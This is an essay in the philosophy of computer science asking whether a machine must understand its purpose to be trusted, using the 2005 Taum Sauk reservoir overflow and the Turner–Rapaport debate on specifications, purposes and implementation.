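# Whether a machine must understand its goals to be trusted

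## Programs, specifications and the question of understanding

The philosophy of computer science studies what programs are, how they relate to the machines that run them, and what it means for a program to be correct. It also has to address understanding. People do not normally suppose that a computer understands what its instructions are for, yet they depend on computers, sometimes for their lives. Some machines now choose their own actions, and a few choose their own goals, which raises the question of whether such a machine must understand its purpose before anyone can rightly trust it. This question mixes purpose, meaning, execution and trust, and most of the vocabulary for separating them comes from the study of ordinary programs.

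### A pump controller in Missouri

An ordinary program ran the pumps at Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage power station in Missouri. The owner, AmerenUE, pumped water into a reservoir on a levelled mountain top when demand for electricity was low, and let it run back down through turbines when demand rose. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so the pumps had to stop in time to keep it from overflowing. By 2005 they were controlled by a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. It calculated the water level from the average reading of pressure sensors in pipes deep in the reservoir, and was programmed to stop one pump at an indicated elevation of 1,592 feet and the other at 1,594. The lowest point of the reservoir wall was at about 1,597 feet.

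Early on 14 December 2005 one pump stopped automatically at an indicated 1,591.6 feet. A remote operator, under instructions to stop the other just short of its automatic cut-off, stopped it at an indicated 1,593.7 feet, when water was already going over the wall. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an independent report for the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), traced the overflow to the sensors. Their pipes had worked loose and bowed, pulling the sensors up to where the water pressure was lower, so the indicated level was roughly four feet below the real one. Two backup probes should have caught this, but according to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) someone had moved them above the lowest part of the wall, where they could get wet only once the reservoir was already overflowing. The embankment gave way,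 and the reservoir emptied through a state park in about 25 minutes.

The level control followed its program. It compared the level reading with a set limit and would have stopped the last pump when the reading reached that limit. It had no concept of a dam or of the campground below. The evening before, with both pumps running, the indicated level had stayed the same for about twelve minutes, while the water must have risen about two feet. Anyone who knew what the number represented had reason to find this strange, but the controller, which lacked that knowledge, kept pumping.

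The people at Taum Sauk understood the goal, but their record is mixed. In September some of them noticed wet patches on the wall, climbed on top of a vehicle to look over it, and found the water within four inches of the top. They corrected the reading by 0.4 feet. In October, having seen that the pipes were moving, they lowered the cut-off by two feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as one internal message put it. The controller contained nothing corresponding to that purpose. Yet the correction was too small. The operators also had graphs of the water level, but when Hendron and colleagues interviewed them, all but one said they had never seen anything unusual there. The reservoir had run since 1963 without a breach, under earlier controls that understood no more than the new ones did. The engineers had anchored the old instruments to the concrete, but they left the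 new pipes unanchored to avoid putting bolt holes in a new liner. Anchoring those pipes might well have done more to protect the park than any understanding of the goal.

### The basic terms

Several different things at Taum Sauk could go by the name of "what the controller was supposed to do", and they need separate words.

A specification states what a system should do and serves as the standard for judging it correct. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, uses a small example from arithmetic. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. In symbols, with D(z, x) for "z divides x":

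Gcd(x, y, z) means D(z, x) ∧ D(z, y) ∧ ∀w (D(w, x) ∧ D(w, y) → w ≤ z)

This definition includes no method for finding z. Turner points out that it becomes a specification only when someone gives it authority over a program, so that if the two conflict, the program has to change. Turner calls this authority "governance". A program is then correct if Gcd(x, y, z) holds whenever it returns z for the inputs x and y.

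An algorithm is a finite, unambiguous procedure that an executor, such as a processor or a schoolchild with a pencil, can carry out step by step. One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, x and y. The executor divides x by y and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is zero, y is the answer. If not, the executor replaces x with y and y with the remainder, then divides again. Starting from 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.

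Beyond this core, there is no agreed definition of an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* collects several. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required an algorithm always to terminate, which would exclude a pump controller's endless loop but not a single pass through it. Yuri Gurevich's axioms do not assume termination. R. K. Hill's definition has an algorithm "accomplishing a given purpose", but whether the definition should include a purpose is also disputed.

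A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can run. Turner, for example, writes Euclid's method in a few lines of a small language named WHILE. To implement something abstract is to realise it in a language or a machine. Turner's lines implement the algorithm, and a computer running them implements the lines.

*Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (Rapaport, 2019) uses "syntax" and "semantics" more broadly than the study of language does. Syntax concerns only the parts of a system and their relations to each other. Semantics concerns the relations between a system and something else by which one interprets it. In the Taum Sauk controller, for example, the number 1,594 was syntactically a constant on one side of a comparison, and semantically a height of water three feet below the lowest point of a wall. In 2005, the comparison still worked correctly, but the controller's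 reading no longer matched the height of the water.

### From intention to execution

Most software passes through more stages than a definition and a few lines of code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six levels, following the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero, and illustrates the upper two with a smartphone app that filters out unwanted calls. Carried on down to the hardware, the example goes like this:

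1. Intention: phone users want to be rid of annoying calls from call centres. Nobody has yet said how.
2. Specification: the app keeps a blacklist of call-centre numbers, updates it every n days and checks each incoming number against it. If the number is on the list, the app tells the phone's call management system to refuse the call; if not, to allow it.
3. Algorithm: a procedure for doing this, including some method of searching the list, such as halving a sorted list again and again until the number turns up or the list runs out.
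4. Source code: the procedure in a language such as Java or Python, which trained programmers can read but a processor cannot run directly.
5. Machine code: the operations that a compiler and an assembler produce from the source code for a particular kind of processor.
6. Execution: the physical running of those operations in somebody's phone.

Each level sets the standard for the one below it. The specification must match the intention, the algorithm must match the specification, and so on down to the electrical events in the phone. There are usually many ways to meet the standard (many search methods would work for the blacklist, and many programs for each method), so it constrains the level below without fully determining it. A malfunction is a failure to match, and it can occur at any level. If the app blocks a call from a friend whose number is not on the blacklist, the fault lies in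 the algorithm or somewhere below it. If a call centre rings from a number it acquired yesterday and the app lets the call through, the app has met its specification, and any fault lies in the specification.

The links between levels also have to be checked in different ways. Mathematical proof can show that one abstract level matches another, for instance that a program does what its specification requires. Execution is physical, so people have to test it. Checking that a specification matches the intention behind it is harder because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this would require access to the mental states of the people who wanted the system. A specification has authority over a program, but in practice people revise it when the system turns out to be impossible or too expensive to build, or when the clients see that it is not what they meant.

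Taum Sauk had faults at more than one level. A code edit in September 2005 had cut one pump's connection to the backup probes. This was a bug, because the program no longer met its specification, but Hendron and colleagues concluded that it played no part in the overflow. The damage came from a mismatch between the specification and the intention behind it. The controller met the specification "Stop the last pump at an indicated 1,594 feet", but this served the intention "Keep the water in the reservoir" only while the indicated level stayed close enough to the real one. Someone who took the specification to be about the real level would place the fault in the sensors instead, so where a malfunction lies depends partly on which statement one judges the system against. On either reading, when the staff lowered the cut-off in October, they were comparing the specification with the intention,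 which the controller could not do at all. If understanding matters to trust, it seems to matter most in making that comparison.

### What Turner and Rapaport dispute

The argument about whether computers need any such understanding can start with an exchange between two philosophers of computer science, Raymond Turner of the University of Essex and William Rapaport of the University at Buffalo. Turner, who wrote the definition-and-program example above, set out a general philosophy of computer science in *Computational Artifacts* (2018). The book treats computational systems as technical artifacts, things that people make to fulfil a function, as they make screwdrivers. Rapaport replied to it in a commentary in the 2020 volume of *Philosophy & Technology*.

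Rapaport agrees with much of Turner's book but rejects three claims he finds in it: that every program must have a purpose, that implementing something is different from giving it a semantics, and that a computer may need some understanding of its own work. Rapaport holds that to implement something is to give it a semantic interpretation, and that neither a human nor a machine needs to understand what it is doing in order to compute.

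Rapaport attributes the thesis about understanding to Turner most loosely. In the abstract, Rapaport reports Turner as saying that computers "might need to understand", but in the conclusion, Rapaport writes that Turner seems to think a program's most basic operations must have a meaning that someone can understand. The first claim is about whatever executes the program, while the second is about its instructions. A person could accept that instructions have meanings while denying that whoever carries them out must know those meanings.

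This raises three questions on which the two authors disagree: whether a program needs a purpose, whether implementing something gives it a meaning, and whether executing a program requires understanding it. Rapaport's commentary does not address the further question of whether a machine must understand anything to be trusted. That question is easily confused with the one about execution, but answering the latter does not settle whether to trust the machine. If Rapaport is right that a machine can carry out any program correctly without understanding any step of it, then the Taum Sauk controller could do its job without understanding anything. AmerenUE could still have been wrong to leave a reservoir to it, because carrying out a program correctly does not help when the program no longer serves its purpose.

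The slide also fails in the other direction. Suppose an executor does have to understand its basic instructions, which for the controller would be things like "compare this number with that one" and "switch off pump 1". A machine could understand all of them without knowing that there was a campground at the bottom of the hill. Understanding an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee understanding the goal it serves, and the goal is presumably what matters to anybody living below a dam. The question about purpose bears on trust in a similarly indirect way. Even if a program is just a list of steps, the people who install it have a purpose, and they can still ask whether the machine would be safer if it knew that purpose.

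### Necessary or sufficient

"Trust requires understanding" can also become the much stronger claim that understanding is necessary for trust, so nobody may rightly trust a machine that lacks it. One good counterexample would refute this, and pocket calculators seem to provide many. A defender could restrict the claim to machines that must act in situations their instructions don't cover, but this gives up the general claim. A defender could also argue that people merely rely on calculators and that trust involves more than reliance, but would then have to explain what more it involves.

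The claim that understanding is sufficient, so that a machine deserves trust once it grasps the goal, seems much less plausible. A swindler may understand a client's goals better than the client does, without caring whether they are met. Even someone who understands a goal and cares about it may not be trustworthy if the facts that reach them are false. The operator who stopped the last pump at Taum Sauk presumably knew what an overflow would mean and wanted to prevent one, but acted on the same wrong number as the controller.

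A person can reject both claims and still think that understanding might make a machine more trustworthy in some circumstances and add nothing in others. The case of the people at the reservoir was roughly similar. Having someone there who would climb on a vehicle to look at the water was worthwhile, even though it was not enough in the end.

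## Whether a program must have a purpose

AmerenUE had a purpose in installing the controller at Taum Sauk, and nobody would deny it. Philosophers of computer science disagree about where such a purpose belongs. It might be part of the program, as the instructions are, or it might belong only to the people who wrote or installed it. In the commentary on Turner, Rapaport puts the choice as one between two forms that a program might take:

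- To accomplish G, do A.
- Do A.

A program might have the form "To G, do A" or just "Do A", where A is an algorithm written in some programming language and G is its purpose. If the first is right, somebody who hands over the instructions without the purpose has handed over only part of the program. If the second is right, the instructions are the whole program, and the purpose is a fact about its makers and users. The choice affects how many programs there are in a given case and what it means for one of them to go wrong.

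### The case for including the purpose

One can build the case for "To G, do A" from three premises:

1. A program is an artifact, and an artifact has a function as well as a structure.
2. Only a purpose can separate a good run of a program from a bad one.
3. An algorithm is, by definition, a way of accomplishing a given purpose.

The premise about artifacts comes from Turner, who distinguishes an artifact's function from its structure. A screwdriver's function is to turn screws, and its structure is a handle attached to a piece of metal that fits the head of a screw. For Turner, the function is what a device is supposed to do and the structure is what it actually does, so a program has a bug when its structure does not fulfill its function. If programs were described only by their structure, nothing they did would count as a bug.

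One way to derive function from structure is the causal theory, on which a thing's function depends on its physical capacities. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because it can contract and expand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this works badly for artifacts. If the call-filtering app began to block its owner's friends, the causal theory would count that as a new function of the app, not a fault. It would also count heating as a function of the phone, since phones warm up during long calls. On the intentional theory, the designer or the user determines the function. This handles both cases, but leaves unclear whether the function is in the artifact or in somebody's mind. Turner wants to combine the theories, on the grounds that there is no function without an implementation and no intention without clients, developers and users. That seems right, but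 anyone who thinks the function is in somebody's mind can agree and still prefer "Do A".

The premise about good and bad runs comes from Suber (1988). *What is Software?* tries out a definition of software as any pattern that a machine can read and execute. The definition fails to separate programs from noise, which the word "execute" was supposed to do. If somebody runs random bits as a program, they will probably crash at once, but the pattern still made the machine crash. Some programs of the 1980s even had menu options that triggered a crash, because their programmers had provided no other way to exit. Suber argues that we can tell a crash from a good execution only by considering what the programmer wanted. Any other criterion, such as counting whatever ends within five seconds as a crash, would be arbitrary.

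Suber nevertheless defends the view that software is pattern and nothing else, so purpose is not part of it. Suber accepts that this view makes "executable" an empty requirement, because crashes count as executions. The definition is meant to leave room for software that nobody wrote, which might include the patterns in a brain or in DNA. Suber also warns against defining bad software as non-software, a mistake that philosophers have made about bad art and bad law. So the argument supports the claim that nobody can call a run good or bad without a purpose, but not the claim that a program must have a purpose.

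Hill (2016), in *What an algorithm is*, includes purpose in the definition of an algorithm. Hill defines an algorithm as a finite, abstract structure of commands that requires no judgement to follow and that accomplishes "a given purpose under given provisions". One of Hill's examples is Rot13, which shifts each letter of a text 13 places along the alphabet. Those instructions don't include the fact that Rot13 is a simple cipher, or that applying it twice restores the original text because English has 26 letters. The "provisions" are the conditions under which a procedure works. For instance, searching a list by repeatedly halving it works only if the list is already in order.

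A person who knows how to shift the letters but has never heard of ciphers is missing something, though perhaps not part of the algorithm, since they could still encode a message correctly. Hill deliberately starts from how people name, teach and use algorithms. People do teach algorithms along with their purposes, but this does not show that the purpose is part of the algorithm. They also teach chess openings along with the names of the players who made them famous, and those names are not part of the openings.

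Hill's definition also fits awkwardly with Suber's argument. For Hill, an algorithm for sorting does sort, and if the cards come out in the wrong order, somebody has implemented it badly. An algorithm therefore cannot fail to meet its purpose. Programs can fail, but Hill answers only "Maybe" to the question of whether every program implements the accomplishment of a given task, and keeps a shorter definition, without the purpose, as a fallback. The three premises do not quite establish that every program must have a purpose, because the one author who puts purpose into a definition is defining algorithms rather than programs.

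The philosopher Nathan Salmon proves that there is no mechanical method for finding out whether a given procedure is effective. If success is part of what makes something an algorithm, then no mechanical test will pick out the algorithms. This isn't much of a reason to prefer "Do A" to Hill's view, because many definitions that leave out the purpose still require an algorithm to halt, and no mechanical test can settle that in every case either.

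### The case for leaving it out

Rapaport's simplest counterexample is a program that does arithmetic for no reason, such as multiplying its input by 7, subtracting 12 and squaring the result. The program would run, and a programmer reading it could say exactly what each line did. One reply is that its author must have wanted something, if only to make a point about programs, but a random string of bits that happened to run would have no author. Hill is willing to count trivial programs as algorithms by imagining someone who wants the result. If any imagined purpose is enough, requiring a purpose excludes very little.

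A program can also have a purpose and fail to serve it. Someone who means to sort a list in ascending order might reverse one comparison and sort it in descending order instead. The program is wrong, but it still expresses an algorithm. Rapaport compares programs with sentences. People make sentences to express thoughts, yet a linguist can study the sentences without knowing the thoughts, and Lewis Carroll could write grammatical nonsense in *Jabberwocky*.

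Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that evolution can be an algorithm, and can have produced human beings, without being an algorithm *for* producing them. Someone who accepts Hill's definition can refuse to call evolution an algorithm. Hill already excludes the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid appear and vanish by fixed rules, because the game has no set goal at which to stop. The disagreement then begins to look like one about how to use the word "algorithm".

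The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers a way to identify a program without mentioning its purpose. The account applies to Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of instructions. Piccinini tells the symbols apart by their shape and ignores what they stand for, so two machines with the same instructions are the same machine. An example in Rapaport (2015), *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, shows what this avoids. Take a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. The philosopher Michael Rescorla points out that textbooks differ over how strokes represent numbers:

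- If n strokes stand for n, the machine turns 3 into 6, and computes 2n.
- If n + 1 strokes stand for n, then 3 is four strokes. The machine writes eight, which stand for 7, so it computes 2n + 1.
- If n + 1 strokes stand for n in the input but n strokes stand for n in the output, the machine turns 3 into 8, and computes 2n + 2.

The machine does the same thing each time. According to Piccinini, its instructions uniquely determine which machine it is. But Rapaport observes that there are many correct descriptions of what it does, one about strokes and another for each way of interpreting them.

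Piccinini draws a comparison with a loom, which weaves the pattern it is set up for whatever the thread. Rapaport adds that a loom set up for the American flag will weave the flag's pattern in puce, purple and plum if given thread in those colours. That is a fair defence of "Do A", although the cloth would be no use to someone who wanted an American flag.

### Chess and the Six Day War

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, following a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined two computers that go through exactly the same internal steps, though one plays chess and the other simulates the Six Day War. Rapaport mentions a similar real case, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles.

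Fodor's two computers run one program if programs have the form "Do A", and two if they have the form "To G, do A". Neither count seems absurd, since a technician repairing the machines would have one thing to learn, while a customer in a shop would want to know which one played chess. But suppose the program lets a piece capture another piece on its own side. This is a bug in chess, though it may be a merit in a simulation of a war, where armies sometimes fire on their own troops. The instructions are the same in both cases, so nobody could find the error by studying them alone. A defender of "Do A" can accept this, since the error can be relative to a purpose that isn't part of the program.

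The reverse case, with one purpose and two sets of instructions, is harder for "Do A". Developers constantly rewrite programs to make them faster and still call the result the same program. But if syntax alone identifies a program, even a one-bit change produces a new one. Suber suggests that when people are tempted to call two different patterns the same program, they are thinking of two human products made for the same purpose. A looser syntactic test, such as whether both versions use the same algorithm, fails when the new version is faster because its algorithm is better. So people at least sometimes judge whether two programs are the same by what they are for.

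### Hollandaise on the Moon

The philosopher Carol Cleland uses the example of a recipe for hollandaise sauce. In Rapaport's version, the recipe says to mix eggs and oil, which gives a smooth emulsion on Earth. Suppose the same steps give only a mess on the Moon. Cleland holds that whether an everyday procedure like this is effective depends on the causal processes it sets off, just as instructions for lighting a fire are not effective under water. The recipe therefore fails on the Moon, in her view. Piccinini holds that it works as well there as anywhere, because the cook has carried out every step.

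Cleland uses the example to argue that physical procedures can do things that no Turing machine can. In *Cleland on Church's Thesis and the Limits of Computation*, Peterson and Lepage agree that an abstract machine cannot make a sauce, but deny that much follows from this. They describe a sauce-making machine as a Turing machine plugged into a food processor. A Turing machine could do the computing part, which is determining the next step, and the rest is kitchen equipment.

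This division suits "Do A". If the algorithm is only the part that decides what comes next, being on the Moon does not change it. Rapaport recalls a similar failure at a demonstration of a robot that stacked blocks. One block was slightly out of place, the robot dropped it, and the program went on executing "perfectly", because it had been written on the assumption that every action succeeds. Anyone who wants sauce or a stack of blocks would also be right to say that the whole system failed, because they are judging it by whether it achieved G, while the defender of "Do A" is asking whether it did A.

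Hill would reject the example, because recipes require judgement and so are not algorithms. But Hill's definition can still handle the Moon case. Being on Earth is one of the provisions under which the procedure achieves its purpose, and the definition does not cover what happens when those provisions fail.

### The same code in base 10 and base 13

In the sauce case the physical result changes, but in an example from Rescorla only the reading of the result changes. Two machines run Euclid's method, written in a few lines of the programming language Scheme. The users of one machine write numbers in base 10, and the users of the other write them in base 13. Both groups type in 115 and 20.

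In base 10 the method runs as follows:

115 = 5 × 20 + 15; 20 = 1 × 15 + 5; 15 = 3 × 5 + 0

The last divisor is 5, so the greatest common divisor is 5. In base 13, though, the digits 115 mean one 169, one 13 and five units, which makes 187, and 20 means 26. Written in ordinary base-10 figures, the correct calculation for those numbers is:

187 = 7 × 26 + 5; 26 = 5 × 5 + 1; 5 = 5 × 1 + 0

The greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. But if the two machines are physically alike, as Rescorla describes them, the base-13 machine will print 5 like the base-10 machine, and 5 divides neither 187 nor 26. The first error occurs at the first division, where the base-13 machine writes the remainder as 15, which means 18 in base 13. The correct remainder is 5. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine executes the program for computing greatest common divisors.

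Rapaport, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro, answers with a different set-up. Common Lisp, a close relative of Scheme, has separate settings for the base in which it reads numbers and the base in which it prints them. With both set to 13, the machine converts the typed digits into its internal form of 187 and 26, runs the same code and prints 1. Both machines are now right, but they are no longer physically alike because their settings differ, so this changes the example more than it answers Rescorla. It does help locate the problem in the link between digits and numbers rather than in Euclid's method.

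In Rescorla's original case, a defender of "Do A" has to say that both machines run the same algorithm correctly, but that only people who use base 10 can use it to find greatest common divisors. A defender of "To G, do A" has to say that the base-13 machine has a faulty remainder step. The second description is closer to what that machine's users would say, but it also means that the step would stop being faulty if people who use base 10 bought the machine.

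### Separating "what" from "why"

Part of the difficulty is that "purpose" can mean two things in these examples. It can mean the function that a program should compute, in the mathematical sense of a pairing of inputs with outputs, or it can mean the reason for wanting that function computed. David Marr, who studied vision, ran these together in an influential scheme from 1982. Marr described any information-processing system at three levels: what it does, how it does it, and how some physical thing realises it. Some readers take the top level to be a mathematical function, others a task that the system exists to perform. The philosophers Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel suggest that it contains both a "what" and a "why", and Rapaport splits it accordingly. With f for the function, i for the input and o for the output, this gives four levels:

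- What: do f(i) = o. For example, find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.
- Why: to G, do f(i) = o. To reduce a fraction to its lowest terms, find the greatest common divisor of its top and bottom.
- Algorithm: to G, compute f by the algorithm A. The same, using Euclid's method.
- Implementation: to G, compute f by an implementation of A. The same, on a particular computer.

A function that computes the greatest common divisor of 18 and 48 returns 6, which can be used to reduce the fraction 18/48 to 3/8. A builder could use the same computation for a completely different purpose, to find that 6 inches is the largest size of square tile that covers an 18-by-48-inch floor without cutting.

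This split weakens the argument from good and bad runs. A tester needs f to check a program's answer for 18 and 48, and the definition of the greatest common divisor supplies f without mentioning fractions or tiles. The tester needs G only to ask whether f was the right function to compute. The Taum Sauk controller failed at the "why" on the night the wall gave way, but it could still have passed every test of the "what".

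### Writing the purpose into the program

Rapaport reports a proposal by Shapiro that might satisfy both sides. Shapiro holds that algorithms do have the form "To G, do A", but that G must include everything relevant, as in "to make hollandaise sauce on Earth" or "to find the greatest common divisor of two integers in base 10". Programmers should then put G into the program's preconditions and postconditions, which are statements of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. People also use these statements to prove programs correct. Fodor's two computers would then run different programs, because one program's conditions would mention chess pieces and the other's would mention soldiers. The sauce program could check its location and print an error message if it was on the Moon.

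This is excellent advice to programmers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has pointed out that blueprints easily get separated from buildings, whereas a specification can stay inside the code as a comment. But it is doubtful that this settles the philosophical question. A comment has no effect on what the machine does, so a defender of "Do A" can say that the purpose is written next to the program and is not part of it. A condition that the machine checks as it runs does have an effect, but it is then another instruction and so part of A.

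The requirement to include "everything relevant" is also hard to meet. The people who programmed the Taum Sauk controller would have had to write down that the sensor pipes must stay in place, and give the controller a way to check. The added words would need interpreting too. Rapaport repeats a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that giving a subroutine a name does not give it the meaning of that name, so if a program is labeled "chess", something has to make that label be about chess.

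### Whether a machine's workings reveal its purpose

Saul Kripke argued that it is impossible to determine a machine's intended function from the machine itself, without labels. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of software because what matters is the role they play, not what they are made of. Burgess (2016) sets out the argument in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984.

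A device that people use for multiplying has limited storage and will eventually break, so it cannot give the product of every pair of numbers. Suppose we define "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product when both inputs are below some number N, and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Every answer the device will ever give fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication, so what makes the device a multiplier?

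Whether a device has broken down depends on what it was supposed to do. Printing zero for some gigantic input is a malfunction if the device is a multiplier, but correct if it is a "nultiplier", which is supposed to give zero for such inputs. This is a problem for the natural answer that a device is a multiplier if it would give the product for larger numbers too, provided it never ran out of storage or broke down. It may well be a physical fact that a device is malfunctioning *as an implementation of* a certain program, but one still has to say which program it implements. People rarely notice the problem because they know that somebody designed the device to multiply, but if the same object had fallen from the sky, nothing would settle which program it implemented.

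Kripke had earlier raised a similar puzzle about people, who might use "plus" to mean a function other than addition. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, notes that larger sums don't solve the puzzle, since everyone has some number they have never reached in a calculation. Feser also thinks the case against functionalism holds whatever the puzzle shows about human thought and language.

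The philosopher Jeff Buechner has developed the argument furthest. In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012), he treats it as a corollary of Kripke's work on following rules. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), he extends it to ordinary computers and argues that it threatens the usual definition of them as physical machines that perform physical computations. If nothing physical determines which computation a machine performs, that definition must include something outside physics.

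Critics have answered Kripke in several ways. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual view of when a physical system computes a function survives Kripke's objections without circularity. Others say that the device multiplies because multiplication is the simplest function that fits its answers. Kripke replied that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis argue instead that some distinctions are more natural than others, whatever people think of them, and that the device's behaviour picks out the nearby natural one. Burgess finds this hard to believe, but would like to see Kripke answer it more fully.

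In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer argues that no physical system implements a procedure in its own right, and that which procedure it implements depends on how an observer describes it. Kripke's critics try to avoid this kind of conclusion. The position is consistent, but if it is right, examining the machine alone cannot reveal the instruction "Do A", because the observer who supplies the purpose also supplies A.

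Both sides can use Kripke's argument. Supporters of "To G, do A" can say that without a designer's intention there is no fact about whether a machine is working. Rapaport, on the other side, cites Buechner to support studying programs independently of their purposes, since it may be impossible even in principle to work out which function a program is supposed to compute. The argument is probably more awkward for "Do A" when applied to a physical machine than to a written program, because the written program at least has explicit instructions.

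### Judging a program

The two sides agree on much of this. Rapaport agrees that companies design commercial programs for a purpose, which they set down in a specification, and Suber agrees that good executions are the ones that fulfil the programmer's purpose. Turner and Hill can accept that a machine would go through the same steps if everybody forgot what it was for. Both sides can accept that people need a purpose to judge a program, or at least need to know which function somebody meant it to compute. They disagree about whether that purpose is part of the program or something that people bring to it.

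"Do A" seems the better account of what a program is, since it covers random programs and programs with two uses without making exceptions for them. But its defenders have to accept that a program, taken by itself, cannot be wrong. At Taum Sauk, for example, a code edit disconnected one pump from the backup probes. An inspector who had only the edited code would have seen a controller that ignored those probes for one pump, and some controllers are meant to ignore some inputs. The inspector would have had to find out what the engineers wanted before recognising this as a bug.

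## Whether implementing a specification gives it meaning

An inspector with both the specification and the edited code could have found the Taum Sauk bug by comparing them. Rapaport thinks a program also gives its specification a kind of meaning. Turner objects that a specification could not set the standard for a program if it got its meaning from that program. The kind of meaning Rapaport has in mind matters because, if a machine carried the meaning of its specification just by running correctly, it might have little left to understand.

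### Rapaport's thesis

Rapaport (1999), in *Implementation is Semantic Interpretation*, notes how few computer science textbooks try to define "implementation". One standard text calls it the "realization" of a programming language in a computer system, and leaves "realization" undefined. Rapaport's own answer has three terms:

I is an implementation of an abstraction A in a medium M.

A program implements an algorithm in the medium of a programming language. Similarly, a performance implements a musical score in the medium of an orchestra, and a house implements a blueprint in bricks and mortar. A sequel, Rapaport (2005), *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, adds that the full relation may also include an implementing agent and a purpose, but does not pursue this.

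Rapaport argues that an implementation is a semantic interpretation of what it implements. He counts any correspondence between two domains as semantic if someone uses one of them to understand the other. Which domain is syntactic and which is semantic therefore depends on that use, not on the domains themselves. For example, a program helps people understand the algorithm it implements, but the program may itself need interpreting, and the running process can then help people understand the program.

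One critic, Bozşahin, has challenged Rapaport on this with the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her teacher poured water over one of Keller's hands while spelling "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Rapaport's reply, *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, reports that Bozşahin asked how Keller knew the water was the semantics and not more syntax. On Rapaport's definition, the water counts as the semantics because Keller was already familiar with it and used it to make sense of the spelling, so the two sensations themselves don't have to settle the question.

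Rapaport also argues that implementation differs from the relation between a kind and its instances, because implementation can go in both directions. A programmer can build lists out of records, or records out of lists, so each data type can implement the other. By contrast, Plato is an instance of a human being, but no human being is an instance of Plato.

### A stack made from an array

Rapaport's main example is a stack, a data structure that works like a pile of cafeteria trays. One can "push" a new item onto the top or "pop" the top item off, so the last item in is the first one out. Some programming languages have no stacks but do have arrays, which are rows of numbered cells, A[0], A[1] and so on up to A[n]. A programmer can implement a stack in an array like this:

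- The top of the stack is A[0].
- To push an item, move everything along by one cell and put the new item in A[0].
- To pop an item, take out whatever is in A[0] and move everything else back by one cell.

If someone pushes 5 and then 8, the array has 8 in A[0] and 5 in A[1]. Popping returns 8 and leaves 5 on top, as it should.

The array also adds details that are not part of the idea of a stack. An abstract stack has no maximum size, but an array of 100 cells overflows at the 101st item. Rapaport calls this a side effect of the medium. The same code also implements a different abstraction, a stack of at most 100 items, for which the limit is essential. Other details don't affect users, who couldn't tell if a programmer put the top of the stack at A[n] instead.

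A program can have more than one interpretation at once. Rapaport describes a record in a Pascal program that holds a student's name, major and grade average. A compiler turns the record into data that a machine can store, but the record also corresponds to an actual student. Rapaport counts both correspondences as semantic. The cut-off level in the Taum Sauk controller likewise corresponded both to bits in memory and to a height of water, but implementing the program established only the correspondence to bits. So even if implementation is always a semantic interpretation, it need not be the one that matters for the safety of people living below a dam.

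### Turner's objections

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosophy of computer science gives the fullest statement of Turner's case. Its main premise is that a semantic account must be normative, meaning that it must determine when someone uses an expression correctly. *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* (Turner 2013) applies this premise to programming languages. Strings of symbols alone do not determine whether a program is correct, so somebody has to give them semantic content. Turner argues that an implementation cannot provide it.

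Computer scientists regard translation as a standard case of implementation. A compiler, for example, translates a Java program into machine code. If nobody has settled what the machine code means, the translation doesn't settle what the Java means either, just as a Hungarian word doesn't explain a Finnish one to somebody who speaks neither language. Turner, quoted by Rapaport, complains that this would "just pass the burden of meaning onto another language."

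Turner thinks Rapaport has the relationship between stacks and arrays backwards. If the array code popped the oldest item instead of the newest, programmers would correct the code rather than conclude that they had been wrong about stacks. Turner makes the same point about sets and lists. The union of the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} is {1, 2, 3}, which has three members. A programmer might represent sets as lists and form unions by joining the lists end to end, which gives 1, 2, 2, 3. A program that counted the entries would then report four members, and the programmer would have to change the way it counted, because the lists have to satisfy the axioms for sets.

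Physical machines raise the same problem. The philosopher Timothy Colburn suggests that the instruction A := 13 × 74 is ambiguous. It can mean that A takes the value of 13 times 74, or that a memory location receives whatever the machine physically computes for 13 × 74. But if what the machine does is part of the meaning, a machine that stored 961 because of a power failure would have changed what "×" meant. People would say it got the answer wrong, because 13 × 74 is 962.

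### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport answers that he proposed an implementation as a way of understanding a language, never as a definition of it. Someone whose programming language has lists but no sets can understand sets through lists without taking the lists to define what sets are. The lists only have to preserve the axioms for sets, as Turner himself says.

As for passing on the burden of meaning, Rapaport thinks that this is unavoidable, and gives a regress argument:

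1. To understand a domain S semantically is to understand it in terms of another domain, T.
2. This works only for someone who already understands T.
3. They may understand T in terms of a third domain, but the chain has to stop somewhere.
4. It can stop only at a domain that they understand in its own terms, through its parts, their properties and their relations to one another. That is syntactic understanding.

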